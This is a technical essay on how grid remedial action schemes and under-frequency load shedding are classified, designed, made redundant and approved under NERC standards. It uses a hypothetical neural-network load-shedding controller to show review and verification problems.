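The utility decided in advance to guard against voltage collapse, so the controller arguably detects "predetermined" conditions, and NERC specifically names central undervoltage shedding as a RAS. A vendor might object that nobody listed the voltage patterns that make the controller act. NERC's reason for excluding voltage regulation, that it works in all conditions, gives this objection some support. The objection would be stronger for a controller that continually adjusts generators to prevent overloads and has no distinct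 trigger.

The scheme probably would not qualify as limited impact. If the controller fails to act, the city may black out, and the utility would have to show that the rest of the grid could withstand the sudden loss of the city's demand. If the controller acts needlessly, it could shed up to 400 MW of load. Both the old western class and NERC's 2013 proposal set the threshold for load loss at 300 MW. Neither threshold binds the coordinator, but both suggest that 400 MW is not a small loss.

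The learned controller would also need a larger study of false operations than the logic table, which always sheds the same 400 MW. The learned controller could shed different amounts at any of the twelve substations, and the largest total might not do the most harm. Engineers should look for the most harmful pattern the equipment permits, whether or not the controller produced it in testing. They can do this without understanding the neural network's weights, so the limited impact test suits a learned controller much better than a review of its logic does.

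The utility could avoid RAS classification by putting a small trained network in a relay at each substation, with each relay reading only its local voltage. Those relays would count as distributed undervoltage load shedding. Under NERC's PRC-010-2, the planner developing the programme would have to evaluate its effectiveness, but the approval process in PRC-012-2 would not apply. Twelve networks trained on the same simulations could share the same mistake, so it is hard to justify the lighter requirements on grounds of risk.

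### One controller with several jobs

The exclusions are hardest to apply when one controller does several jobs. Suppose the utility extends its controller to switch capacitors and send AGC signals. Each added job would be exempt on its own, but the load shedding would not. According to FERC, NERC noted that an excluded scheme can still be a RAS if it works as part of a broader one. The final definition kept the phrase "do not individually constitute", which one commenter in NERC's 2014 consultation had warned could be read to mean that several exempt functions together might make a RAS.

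In conventional control-centre software, NERC counts only the functions that meet the definition of a RAS as part of the RAS. Engineers can identify the load-shedding program and submit it for review. A single neural network may have no separate load-shedding part, because the same weights can influence all its outputs. Retraining it to regulate voltage better could change when it sheds load.

The cautious course is to treat the whole neural network as a RAS, even though routine improvements to its voltage regulation might then need the reliability coordinator's approval. The utility could instead train a separate network for load shedding and submit only that one. The two networks might coordinate less well than a single one would, and the utility would still have to show that they do not interfere with each other.

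## Limiting what an automatic scheme may do

The damage a wrong action can do depends on what the equipment permits. Designers therefore restrict when a scheme may act, what evidence it needs first and how many megawatts it may trip. Most of these restrictions are outside the program that makes the decision, so many of them would also work on a learned controller.

### Arming

Losing a line may make generators unstable at heavy load but do no harm at light load. If a scheme is armed only at heavy load, a false trigger at other times trips nothing. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal utility, reported that its high generation-dropping scheme was armed 47.1% of the time over three years, with monthly figures ranging from 9.8% to 99.9%.

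The *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from WECC, the regional reliability body for western North America, allows both manual and automatic arming. Operators who arm by hand should get a recommendation from software or a written procedure, and they can override the software's choice of which loads to trip. They can consider things the software does not measure, but they may be busy or late when flows rise quickly. Automatic arming avoids this delay but relies on good measurements. Dispatchers should at least be able to see whether the scheme is armed.

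Utilities and grid operators disagree about how elaborate automatic arming should be. Miller, Schloss and colleagues (2009), in *PacifiCorp’s Jim Bridger RAS*, explain that designers have to assume the worst about anything a scheme does not measure. Each new version of the Jim Bridger scheme has measured more than the last, so that it trips fewer generators needlessly. California's grid operator, CAISO (2023), preferred a simpler approach and proposed avoiding "dynamic arming", in which the generators to be tripped change with output and line flows. It would connect only the most effective generators to a scheme and count them at their full interconnection capacity, whatever they are producing. Such a scheme may trip more generation than it needs to on some days, but it is easier to model and review.

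The invented controller is relatively elaborate, with 72 measurements and no arming level. The utility could still add an arming rule that blocks the controller's output unless imports are high enough that losing two lines would endanger the city. Comparing imports with that one threshold would prevent needless shedding when imports are low.

### Triggers

An event-based scheme detects an outage, such as a line's breakers opening, and takes a planned action without waiting to see how the grid responds. A condition-based scheme acts on measurements such as low voltage, whatever caused them. Event-based schemes are faster, and they are easier to test because they cover a fixed list of events, but they miss any event not on that list.

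Some condition-based schemes keep measuring system conditions and adjust their action in steps. They can match the response to the size of the disturbance, but WECC warns that they are usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe disturbance. The invented controller works this way, so its owner has to show that it is both fast enough and accurate.

Even a simple event can be hard to detect reliably. A breaker's status contact can give a false reading during maintenance, for example. According to Zhang and Rodriguez, Southern California Edison therefore checks both that a line's breakers are open and that no current is flowing in them. The scheme also accepts a trip signal from the line's protective relays, which can save 17 to 80 milliseconds because the scheme does not have to wait for the breaker to move.

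### Fixed actions and megawatt caps

Conventional schemes usually choose from a short list of actions. AESO, Alberta's grid operator, posted many examples in *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2026), a table that dates from 2007. When the Serrano–Valley line in Southern California fails, a scheme trips about 200 MW of load at Valley. The scheme for the lines between Oregon and California has a longer list, including tripping generators in the Northwest, switching capacitors and connecting a large resistor that absorbs surplus power.

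Planners set a minimum action for each contingency and, where it matters, a maximum. Shedding too little load leaves the original problem unsolved, and shedding too much can push the voltage too high.

WECC advises that generation-dropping schemes in the western grid should never trip more generation than the largest loss the grid is designed to withstand, unless they also shed load to cover the excess. Otherwise the scheme could lower the frequency enough to start under-frequency load shedding.

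Lower caps reduce the harm from a false trip but restrict how much power the grid can carry. CAISO recorded a concern that lowering its limit of 1,150 MW for the loss of a single element could force generators to limit their output over the long term.

### The Jim Bridger scheme in detail

The Jim Bridger plant has four 530 MW coal units and sends most of its power west over three 345 kV lines. If one of those lines fails while the plant is running at high output, the generators can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. The scheme prevents this by tripping generation.

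It monitors the status of eleven lines at high speed, along with the type of any fault and whether it is close to the plant. More slowly, it collects power flows, equipment outages and the number of series capacitors in use, which affect how much power the lines can carry. Every 200 milliseconds it calculates up to 64 arming levels. An arming level is the power flow above which a particular contingency would require tripping. The scheme then calculates how much to trip:

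generation to shed = K · (F − A) − X

F is the power flow or plant output, A is the arming level and K is a coefficient that usually equals one. X is the generation the scheme has tripped in the previous five seconds. For example, if the flow is 2,200 MW and the arming level is 1,750 MW, the scheme must trip 450 MW of generation. If it trips a 530 MW unit and a further fault two seconds later requires 700 MW to be tripped, it trips only another 170 MW.

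The controllers choose in advance which units to trip and store the choice in a table of contingencies and actions. When a line fails, they only have to look up the action. Operators can see the table on a screen, so they know beforehand what the scheme will do.

For the most severe faults, the unit must be disconnected within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds. According to Miller and colleagues, the line relays take 16 milliseconds, the scheme is allowed 20 and the generator's breaker takes 25, for a total of 61. For a fault on a single phase, the scheme waits because the fault may spread to other phases. If the scheme acted at once, it might trip one unit for the mild fault and then more units when the fault became severe.

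*Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* describes how the owners added three wind farms to the generation the scheme can trip. The farms are farther away, so the scheme has to trip about 130 MW of wind in place of 100 MW of coal generation. They can also trip later, up to eight cycles after the fault.

The scheme may trip no more than two coal units in one scan of its inputs. If tripping two would split the plant's substation in half, it trips only the largest one plus wind generation, even if the total differs from the calculated amount. A neighbouring scheme at Idaho Power can also request trips, but the design blocks further requests after two units in 30 minutes.

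The cap on wind is 627 MW, but if no combination within the cap is enough, the last of the published selection steps selects the largest wind combination "greater than" the cap. This may be a misprint. Anyone reviewing the scheme should ask whether it is, because if the wording is correct, the cap does not apply in the most severe cases.

The arming calculation uses eight tables of 256,000 numbers each, about two million in all. A conventional scheme can therefore be as large as a neural network, with too many numbers for anyone to check by eye. But each number applies to a particular contingency, grid condition and season, so an engineer investigating a wrong trip can find the few responsible. This is rarely possible with a neural network's weights.

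### Voting and shared faults

Jim Bridger has two complete systems, each with three controllers, and a system trips a generator only if at least two of its controllers signal a trip. Suppose the controllers fail independently and each misses 2% of real events. The chance that exactly two miss the same event is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, or 0.1176%, and the chance that all three do is 0.02³, or 0.0008%, so the system misses about 0.12% of events. If each controller also sends a false trip signal on 0.5% of occasions, the system trips a generator falsely on about 0.0075% of occasions.

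Now suppose some of each controller's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a wrong setting. Voting removes none of those errors. In the table, each controller's total error rate is unchanged.

| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 2% | 0.5% |
| Two of three, all errors independent | 0.12% | 0.0075% |
| Two of three, a tenth of errors shared | 0.30% | 0.056% |
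| Two of three, half of errors shared | 1.03% | 0.25% |
| Two of three, all errors shared | 2% | 0.5% |

If the controllers share only a tenth of their errors, false trips are more than seven times as frequent as the simple calculation predicts. Adding more controllers would barely help, because the shared errors would remain.

Miller and colleagues write that it would take four carefully selected, simultaneous hardware failures to prevent Jim Bridger from operating. That is strong protection against broken equipment, but all six controllers run the same logic. The three controllers in each system also share a single set of units that determine how severe a fault is. If one of those units is wrong, all three controllers receive the same wrong information and may select the same wrong trip.

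Three copies of one trained network belong in the bottom row of the table for errors of judgement. The utility could instead compare the network with its old logic table, which is likely to make different mistakes. If both had to agree before any load was shed, the network could no longer respond to events missing from the logic table. If either could shed load alone, the city would be exposed to the false trips of both.

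### Redundancy or deliberate over-tripping

Under NERC's standard, the failure of one component must not stop a scheme from achieving its purpose, unless the scheme has limited impact. Owners can meet this requirement by duplicating equipment or by arming more load or generation than they need. Manual backup action is acceptable only if operators have time to take it before equipment exceeds its ratings.

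Duplicating a scheme makes a missed trip less likely but adds another source of false trips. In testing at Jim Bridger, the two systems often chose different actions, mostly because their meters gave slightly different readings. Each could then have tripped a different generator when only one trip was needed. PacifiCorp added a supervisor that compares the planned actions before either system acts. If they differ, it lets the system with healthier equipment act. The supervisor has a backup that uses different hardware and software, which gives some protection against a shared fault.

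Over-tripping needs less equipment than duplication. WECC treats a breaker that fails to open as a credible failure and suggests tripping extra generation equal to the largest unit that might stay connected. But the scheme trips this extra generation even when it works properly. This may be acceptable for a scheme that acts once in ten years. Duplication is easier to justify at Jim Bridger, where the lines average 0.8 faults a week and tripping a large coal unit is expensive.

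### Failed channels and status indications

Schemes often depend on messages from distant substations. NERC advises owners to design the logic so that noise or the loss of a channel cannot cause a false operation. At Jim Bridger, the trip contacts stay open unless the scheme orders a trip, and the software rejects readings that are out of range or come from failed devices.

Doing nothing when a channel fails is safe only if the grid can operate without the scheme. An owner who chooses this response therefore needs a second channel or a plan to reduce power flows, such as the 1,300 MW limit on the Jim Bridger plant when its scheme is out of service.

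Operators need more than one indicator light to know a scheme's status. NERC distinguishes whether a scheme is in service, whether it is armed and whether it is available, meaning able to operate. An automatically armed scheme can be in service but unarmed on a quiet night, which is normal. If it is armed but unavailable, the grid is relying on a scheme that will not work, and operators should reduce flows at once. If a scheme has duplicate systems, each needs its own indications.

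A learned controller needs stricter checks on its inputs, and these have to come before the neural network. If a channel fails and a voltage reads zero, the network will still produce an output, perhaps treating the reading as a real voltage collapse. "Available" should also mean more than working hardware. The owner could have the controller report itself unavailable when the grid is in a condition unlike anything in training, even if the computer is working properly.

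### Suspending automatic generation control

Automatic generation control (AGC) depends on measurements of the power crossing an area's borders. Suppose an area is exporting its scheduled 500 MW, with 300 MW on one line and 200 MW on another. If the meter on the 300 MW line fails and reads zero, the software calculates exports of only 200 MW. With frequency at its normal value, the area control error is 200 − 500, or −300 MW. AGC then raises generation by 300 MW to correct a shortage that does not exist, and real exports rise to 800 MW.

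WECC warns of this failure and suggests comparing the measurements at both ends of a line. If they disagree, the software can use another source. If it has no reliable value, it should stop sending signals and alert the operator. Generators then stay near their last instructed output while their governors continue to respond to frequency, and operators can adjust output manually. Limiting how far AGC may move each generator in one cycle reduces the damage done before anyone notices the fault.

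Old data can be harder to detect than missing data, because a frozen reading still looks plausible. WECC cites the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, when control-centre data failed to update. Jim Bridger's software treats an unchanging value as a sign of poor data, and AGC software can use the same test.

These checks would work equally well if a neural network calculated the AGC signals. Suspension suits AGC because the grid can usually run without it for several minutes. Suspension is much less suitable for emergency load shedding, where a pause of a few seconds could cause a blackout.

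### Filters around a learned controller

A simple program placed between a learned controller and the breakers can block an action, reduce it or replace it. Engineers can verify this program by ordinary methods, even if they cannot verify the controller itself. The table shows four checks that the utility could apply to the invented controller.

| Check | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
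|---|---|---|
| Imports must exceed an arming level | Shedding when the city is not at risk | Needless shedding when imports are high |
| Several buses must show low voltage | Shedding because of one bad meter | A late response if the threshold is too strict |
| Total shedding may not exceed a cap | Excessive shedding | Too little shedding, or the wrong substations |
| The old logic table takes over if the output is late or invalid | Inaction after an event in the table | Inaction after any other event |

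The last row is an example of the fallback mode that Stewart and colleagues recommended in 2025. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) proposes a filter that screens slower actions, such as rerouting power, which usually leave more time for checking than emergency load shedding does.

A filter that only blocks actions cannot guarantee that the grid stays safe. If it rejects a necessary action, it turns a correct decision into a missed trip. It therefore needs a fallback, and the owner has to show that the fallback works when the filter is likely to reject the network's output.

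More elaborate filters can simulate each proposed action and reject those that lead to trouble. They can catch errors that a fixed threshold would miss, but only if the simulator is accurate enough. If the controller was trained on the same flawed grid model that the filter uses, the filter may let the controller's mistakes through, because the two share a fault, as in the voting example. A crude voltage threshold may offer more independent protection.

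Filtering also changes the situations the controller has to respond to. Suppose the controller's output is 150 MW and the filter allows 80 MW. A tenth of a second later, the controller has to respond to a situation that may never have occurred in its training. The developers should therefore train and test the two together, and also test the filter alone.

Another arrangement could be modeled on Jim Bridger's table of planned actions. A network could propose an action for every listed contingency several times a second, and a conventional program could check the proposals before any of those contingencies occurred. Operators would see the proposals in advance, and the trigger would remain a simple event. The network could not respond to unlisted events, which is one of the main reasons for using it, but it could still shed less load than a fixed rule.

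### Capping the example controller at 250 MW

Suppose the utility installs a separate device that limits the hypothetical controller to shedding 250 MW instead of 400 MW. The study of false operations then has to cover losses of up to 250 MW in any pattern across the twelve substations. NERC expects a scheme's official record to include the maximum megawatts it can shed, and the utility could state 250 MW without relying on how the network behaved in tests.

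It would have to prove that the cap works. The device must add up all the load shed during an event, because a limit on each decision would let the controller shed 400 MW in two decisions a tenth of a second apart. The device must also allow for stuck breakers. If it counts every order to disconnect, the scheme sheds too little load when a breaker sticks. Counting only confirmed disconnections lets the controller replace the missing load, but the controller may then exceed the cap when confirmations arrive late.

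The cap makes it harder to ensure that the scheme sheds enough load. Suppose the worst loss of two lines requires 360 MW of shedding, and the original 400 MW included a 40 MW margin for one stuck breaker. With a cap of 250 MW and the same margin, planners can count on only 210 MW, so they have to find the other 150 MW elsewhere.

The utility could import less on hot afternoons until studies show that 210 MW is enough, but this would cost money whether or not a line failed. It could add undervoltage relays at other substations, but would have to show that they act soon enough and do not interfere with the controller. It could also keep part of the old logic table and let it shed 150 MW only when the two named lines trip at high imports.

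Keeping part of the table would bring the most load the scheme could shed back to 400 MW. But the network could shed at most 250 MW of that, and an engineer could read the rule that controls the rest. The utility would also need to show that the two parts do not shed the same customers, since load that one part has already disconnected is no longer available to the other. Even then, the scheme would probably not qualify as limited impact, because its failure could still black out the city.

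## Getting a remedial action scheme approved

If the invented controller failed, it could black out a city, so it would need the full approval process in PRC-012-2. The first three of the standard's nine requirements govern approval. R1 requires the owner to submit information about the scheme, and R2 requires the reliability coordinator to review it. R3 requires the owner to resolve every reliability issue the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service.

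### From "fill-in-the-blank" to Order No. 837

The three standards that FERC held back in 2007 covered the review of new schemes, a database of existing ones and their periodic assessment. FERC called them "fill-in-the-blank" standards because the regional procedures were missing. It neither approved them nor sent them back, so the regions kept reviewing schemes under rules that nobody could enforce.

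According to Henneberg and Erwin in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, FERC also objected to giving the regions the job of approving schemes. Both worked on the replacement standard, Henneberg as chair of the drafting team. The regional bodies audit companies and enforce NERC's standards, so a region might later have to find fault with a scheme it had approved. By 2013 every region had its own review process.

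NERC formed the drafting team in early 2014, the industry approved its text in April 2016, and FERC approved PRC-012-2 in Order No. 837 in September 2017. The standard became enforceable on 1 January 2021, nearly fourteen years after FERC first raised the problem. A revision does not seem close. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists no project to change PRC-012-2, although it names AI tools as one focus for the next three years.

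### What the owner submits

Attachment 1 of the standard lists the information the owner must provide, including maps and wiring drawings, the equipment used, possible interactions with other schemes and the procedure for functional tests. The owner must also describe future changes to the grid that will affect the scheme, since the coordinator deals mostly with day-to-day operation and may not know about them.

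The owner can submit a summary instead of complete technical studies if the summary gives the years, grid conditions and contingencies studied, and convinces the coordinator that the scheme is needed and will work. If the scheme shares a device with other functions, the owner must show that those functions do not make the scheme less reliable. NERC suggests that the owner explain how it will handle firmware upgrades. It would be sensible to ask the same about any learned controller on a shared server.

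The table compares four of the main items for the utility's old logic table and its learned controller.

| Item in Attachment 1 | Logic table | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Events and conditions to remedy | Loss of two named lines at high imports | Whatever set of events the utility decides to claim |
| Actions | Shed 400 MW at twelve substations | Shed any amount up to 400 MW, in any pattern |
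| Summary of studies | One event at various levels of demand and imports | 20,000 training faults, 50,000 test faults and the grid model behind them |
| Detection logic and settings | One rule and one import threshold | Thousands of weights and the software that runs them |

The utility could fill in every line for the learned controller, but the last line would be nearly useless to a reviewer, because a file of weights does not show when the controller will shed load.

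### What the coordinator checks

Attachment 2 is the coordinator's checklist. The design items include whether the scheme solves the problem, acts fast enough, has suitable arming conditions and avoids interfering with other controls. The coordinator also checks that the owner has identified the effects of incorrect operation, and decides whether the scheme has limited impact. The implementation items cover the logic, the failure of a single component, ease of testing and the arming procedure.

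The coordinator may request information beyond the checklist on any aspect of the scheme, so it could demand a learned controller's reward function and list of training scenarios. This weakens the case for a separate rule on learned controllers, but only if coordinators know what to ask for. One coordinator might also request the worst test results while another accepted the average, even though NERC wrote the checklist to make reviews consistent.

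Bonneville thought four months was too long to allow for the coordinator's written feedback. It told FERC that western reviews took two weeks and proposed a limit of four weeks. The west had plenty of experience, since it had 282 of the 552 North American schemes that Henneberg and Erwin counted. FERC kept the four-month limit because it wanted the same limit across the continent and the parties could still agree on a shorter one.

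Reviewing a learned controller could take much more work than FERC expected. FERC estimated that a coordinator would spend 20 hours on each response under R2, including 4 hours of record-keeping. An engineer can check a short logic table in the remaining 16 hours, but would have very little time to examine a grid model, a reward function and the results of 50,000 simulated faults.

### Why the reliability coordinator decides

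A company may install a RAS to save money and overlook a risk to its neighbours. The planning coordinator and the transmission planner also study the grid, but they may have business ties to the owner or have helped plan the scheme. NERC chose the reliability coordinator to review schemes partly to avoid these conflicts of interest. The separation is incomplete because one company can register as both a planner and the reliability coordinator.

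An independent reviewer may know less about the equipment than its owner does. NERC recommends a panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, but only the coordinator has the authority to decide. A coordinator reviewing the invented controller would have to add someone who understands machine learning to the panel.

According to WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* (2019), its subcommittee of RAS specialists reviews a Western scheme alongside the coordinator if an error could cause the loss of at least 300 MW of load or 1,000 MW of generation, if the scheme's hardware crosses coordinators' boundaries, or if a coordinator asks. The subcommittee typically meets three times a year and can hold extra meetings by web or phone. The invented controller would qualify even with a 250 MW cap on shedding, because its failure could black out the whole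 city.

If a scheme crosses the boundaries between coordinators' areas, every affected coordinator has to approve it. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, objected that such schemes would be hard to oversee and that coordinators would duplicate each other's work. FERC was not persuaded and told MISO to pursue any improvements through NERC's process for developing standards.

### Resolving every issue before service

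Under R3, if the coordinator finds that the scheme might fail to act, act falsely or conflict with another scheme, the owner must resolve the issue before the scheme can be approved and put into service. The owner can propose an alternative to the coordinator's remedy, but the coordinator makes the final decision.

Neither the owner nor the coordinator has a deadline at this stage. NERC reasons that the owner wants the scheme in service and that the coordinator knows the risks to the grid without it. But the same pressure could make the review less careful, because a coordinator worried about next summer's voltages has a reason to accept a scheme that is probably good enough.

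### Two tests for one faulty component

A scheme's owner must show what happens when any single component goes wrong, unless the scheme has limited impact. The standard covers false operation and failure to operate as separate cases.

In the false-operation test, one component malfunctions and makes the scheme act when it should not. The grid must remain stable, with no cascading and no equipment above its rating. Voltages must stay within the planners' limits during and after the disturbance.

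In the failure-to-operate test, the event the scheme was built for occurs and one of the scheme's components fails. The grid must still meet the performance that the transmission planning standard, TPL-001-4 or its successor, requires for that event. The standard requires no particular performance for some extreme events, so a scheme that covers only those events needs no redundancy, though it must still pass the false-operation test.

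The false-operation test does not directly limit how many customers lose power. NERC reasons that a scheme may shed load only if the planning standard allows it for the event the scheme responds to, so a false operation sheds no more than that standard already permits. But customers gain nothing from a false operation. The invented controller could disconnect 200,000 homes by mistake and still pass the test, as long as the grid stayed stable and within its limits.

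The test in PRC-012-2 is also narrower than its predecessor, which covered inadvertent operation in general. It covers only inadvertent operation caused by the malfunction of a single component. This change favors designs such as two-out-of-three voting, but the test no longer covers inadvertent operation caused by wrong logic in a scheme whose components all work.

### A plant that goes unstable if one relay fails

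NERC illustrates the failure-to-operate test with a generating plant that becomes unstable after a three-phase fault, a short circuit involving all three conductors of a line. The planning standard does not allow this, so the owner installs a RAS that trips one generating unit and keeps the others stable. If a single relay in the RAS fails, no unit trips and the plant becomes unstable, so the scheme fails the test.

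Suppose the plant has four 500 MW units and the failed relay is the one that detects the fault. NERC lists four kinds of remedy, some of which would help much more than others here.

| Remedy | Would it solve this failure? | What else the owner must check |
|---|---|---|
| A second detecting relay | Yes, if it can trip a unit without the first | The second relay may cause false trips |
| Arming two units instead of one | No, because neither trips if the fault goes undetected | Normal operation would trip 1,000 MW |
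| A different automatic action as backup | Yes, if it has its own detection and acts fast enough | The backup must not interfere with other protection |
| Manual action by operators | No, because instability develops too quickly | |

Arming a second unit would help if one unit's breaker failed, but two relays that depend on one communication channel would fail together if the channel did. The owner therefore has to consider each component separately. NERC's list of typical components includes relays, sensors, communications, batteries, the circuits that open breakers and the devices that process logic.

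Henneberg and Erwin prefer the phrase "immunity to single component failure" to "redundancy", because duplication is only one way to achieve such immunity. Another is to open the breaker on the high-voltage side of a transformer if the one on the low-voltage side fails to open.

The plant's owner might avoid the test if the scheme has limited impact. A scheme that keeps a generating unit from falling out of step can have limited impact if its failure would trip only that unit and the equipment directly connected to it. The owner would need studies showing that the disturbance would spread no further.

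### Regional conditions

Both tests assume that everything else in the scheme is working. If a battery has been dead for a month without anyone noticing, the next failure will be the scheme's second. The October 2025 revision of Directory 7, the northeastern region's criteria for these schemes, addresses this risk. According to IESO, the battery supply now needs an independent alarm at an operations centre staffed around the clock.

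The revision also removed references to R5 through R8 of PRC-012-2 because they did not fit the region's single review process. Those requirements cover incorrect operations, corrective action plans and functional tests. Owners must still meet them under NERC's standard.

Even after a scheme is approved under PRC-012-2, planners may not be allowed to use it in place of a new line. Levitt and colleagues compared the planning rules of seven American grid operators. ERCOT accepts a RAS only for a problem expected to last less than five years. The Southwest Power Pool allows long-term use but by default limits load shedding to 200 MW, so the invented controller would exceed that limit even with a 250 MW cap. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, does not let planners count on a RAS that sheds load.

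In 2015 PJM recommended $275 million of transmission upgrades to simplify its grid and remove the need for a scheme that had protected the Artificial Island nuclear site in New Jersey since 1987.

### What counts as a component of a neural network

Much of the invented controller is ordinary equipment. If its only server fails, the city's voltage may collapse, so the utility needs a second server. If one breaker sticks, the controller has to shed enough load elsewhere. Engineers can check how the controller handles these failures, as they would for any central scheme.

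Failed measurements require more work. An engineer can see from a logic table which inputs affect which actions, but in a neural network any input may affect every output, so the utility would have to test the failure of each of the 72 measurements. If each can read zero, freeze, read high or read low, and the utility tries each fault in 1,000 situations, it needs 72 × 4 × 1,000 = 288,000 simulations. This is quite feasible, since at ten seconds per simulation a hundred processors would finish in eight hours.

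The component is harder to identify when the neural network itself makes a bad decision. One could treat each weight as a component and check what happens if a memory error corrupts it. That would be a reasonable hardware test, but it would not reveal a training mistake, which is usually spread over many weights.

NERC's list suggests that the whole device counts, since it includes devices that "make decisions based on those inputs". On a literal reading, a badly trained network on a working server has not malfunctioned, because it produces the output its weights determine. The controller could then pass both tests and still shed 400 MW unnecessarily.

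The coordinator can decide what counts as a component. It could treat the trained network as one component and any wrong output as a malfunction. The false-operation test would then cover the most harmful command the equipment permits, and the failure-to-operate test would require something else to protect the city when the trained network fails to.

The stricter reading seems justified until a reviewer can check a network about as thoroughly as an ordinary logic table. A vendor could fairly object that reviewers do not assume a logic table is wrong, but they can read the table before approving it.

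### Is an identical copy redundant?

Two servers running the same weights provide redundancy if one server breaks, and the duplicate systems at Jim Bridger are a precedent for counting them as redundant. As with voting, the second server does not protect against a training mistake, because both servers would share it.

The nuclear industry has the same concern about conventional software. NEI (2021), the American nuclear trade association, warned that replacing analogue controls with digital ones can introduce hazards that lead to systematic failures. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs under the same conditions, so a spare part with the same design does not prevent it.

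The utility could keep its old logic table as the backup. Whether that passes the failure-to-operate test depends on which events the utility lists in Attachment 1. If it lists only the loss of the two lines in the table, the table is a backup for every listed event, but planners could not rely on the network's ability to handle other events. If the utility lists those other events too, and the planning standard sets performance requirements for them, it needs a backup that can handle them without the network.

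The narrower claim is easier to approve and probably the better choice for a first installation. But it removes much of the financial case for the controller, because the utility could not raise imports by relying on protection it has not claimed.

### Checking that the logic "appropriately correlates"

The coordinator has to verify that the logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". WECC says owners may document the logic in forms such as equations, flow charts or tables, with all inputs and outputs included. A neural network is a set of equations, so its owner could follow that advice fully without helping the reviewer verify the logic.

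The old logic table has three yes-or-no inputs: whether each of the two lines has tripped and whether imports are high. A reviewer can check all eight combinations, only one of which should shed load. With 72 measurements, each rounded to ten levels, the learned controller has 10^72 combinations, too many for a reviewer to test.

A reviewer can test the controller on a sample of events, preferably ones the developers did not choose. If it handles 50,000 randomly drawn events without a failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/50,000, or 0.006%. That figure applies only to events drawn in the same way, and it depends on the simulator being accurate.

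Some questions allow a proof that covers every input in a range. Take a very small network that reads two voltages, v1 and v2, as fractions of their normal values:

load to shed = 2,000 · max(0, 0.92 − 0.5·v1 − 0.5·v2) MW, up to a limit of 400 MW

If both voltages are at least 0.95, the sum inside the brackets is at most 0.92 − 0.95, or −0.03, so the network sheds nothing. The reviewer can confirm this without a simulation. The same arithmetic shows that one failed meter can trigger the largest possible false operation. If the meter reads zero while the other voltage is normal, the formula gives 2,000 × 0.42, or 840 MW, so the network sheds the full 400 MW.

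Software can calculate such ranges through all the layers of a larger network. The ranges usually widen with each layer, so the software may fail to prove something that is true. A reviewer could still ask for proofs of a few simple statements, for example that the controller never sheds load while all 60 voltages are normal, or that no single false reading can make it shed more than 50 MW.

Proofs of this kind can show that the controller will shed at least 150 MW after a certain pattern of low voltages, but showing that 150 MW is enough to save the city still requires the grid model. The coordinator would need both kinds of evidence. It would also have to decide which statements to prove, because PRC-012-2 does not define "appropriately".

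## Designing automatic under-frequency load shedding

NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (PRC-006-5) governs under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) by separate relays, which does not need the reliability coordinator's approval. Planning coordinators design the programme and must show by simulation that it would stop a falling frequency in time. The standard took effect on 1 April 2021, and western utilities voted to amend this version in April 2026.

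### Islands and the assumed shortfall

The planner first identifies where the grid might break into islands, since a region cut off from its neighbours may be left with far too little generation. PRC-006-5 requires written criteria for choosing these islands, based on past events and system studies. The planner must also include any area that a relay scheme is designed to separate, and one large island covering the whole region or interconnection. Planners whose areas share an island must coordinate their designs.

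The planner then assumes a shortfall in each island:

imbalance = (load − generation) / load

The programme must work for imbalances of up to 25%, but real islands can have larger ones. In July 2025 an overloaded 220 kV line disconnected in the Czech Republic, and part of the grid split off as an island. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), the shortfall there was too large for load shedding to stop the fall in frequency, and the island collapsed immediately.

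Québec has its own version of the rule because its planners do not expect any part of their grid to survive as an island when frequency is low. They instead simulate a list of extreme events that load shedding must withstand, including the loss of an entire power station and the false operation of a remedial action scheme.

### Frequency steps and load blocks

Next, the planner divides the load into blocks and gives each a trigger frequency. A single block would be simpler, but it would disconnect as many customers for a small shortfall as for a large one. Under PRC-006-5, the planner chooses the number and size of the blocks. The table shows two plans used in western North America, as listed in WECC's *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025).

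| Block | WECC plan | Western Power Pool plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% of load at 59.1 Hz | 5.6% at 59.3 Hz |
| 2 | 5.9% at 58.9 Hz | 5.6% at 59.2 Hz |
| 3 | 6.5% at 58.7 Hz | 5.6% at 59.0 Hz |
| 4 | 6.7% at 58.5 Hz | 5.6% at 58.8 Hz |
| 5 | 6.7% at 58.3 Hz | 5.6% at 58.6 Hz |
| Total | 31.1% | 28.0% |

Utilities then have to install the relays. A utility that provides less than 85% of its assigned load shedding commits the most severe grade of violation.

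### The limits a simulation has to meet

In the simulation, frequency must stay between two curves for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. With t in seconds, the sloping parts of the curves are:

lower limit = 57.83 + 0.575 · log₁₀(t) Hz, from 2 to 60 seconds

upper limit = 62.21 − 0.686 · log₁₀(t) Hz, from 4 to 30 seconds

| Time | Lowest frequency allowed | Highest frequency allowed |
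|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 seconds | 58.0 Hz | 61.8 Hz |
| 10 seconds | 58.4 Hz | 61.5 Hz |
| 30 seconds | 58.7 Hz | 61.2 Hz |
| After 60 seconds | 59.3 Hz | 60.7 Hz |

The upper curve exists because a programme can shed too much load. A programme also fails if it stops the fall in frequency but leaves the island at 58.5 Hz.

Another limit applies to voltage divided by frequency, both as fractions of their normal values. A high ratio overheats the iron cores of generators and transformers. The ratio may not exceed 1.18 for more than two seconds in total, or 1.10 for more than 45 seconds. With voltage 8% above normal and frequency at 58.5 Hz, the ratio is 1.08 / 0.975, or about 1.11, so the island could stay in that condition for at most 45 seconds. Load shedding makes this limit harder to meet because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. A planner can therefore require transmission owners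 to switch capacitors, reactors and lines automatically when shedding would otherwise cause overvoltage.

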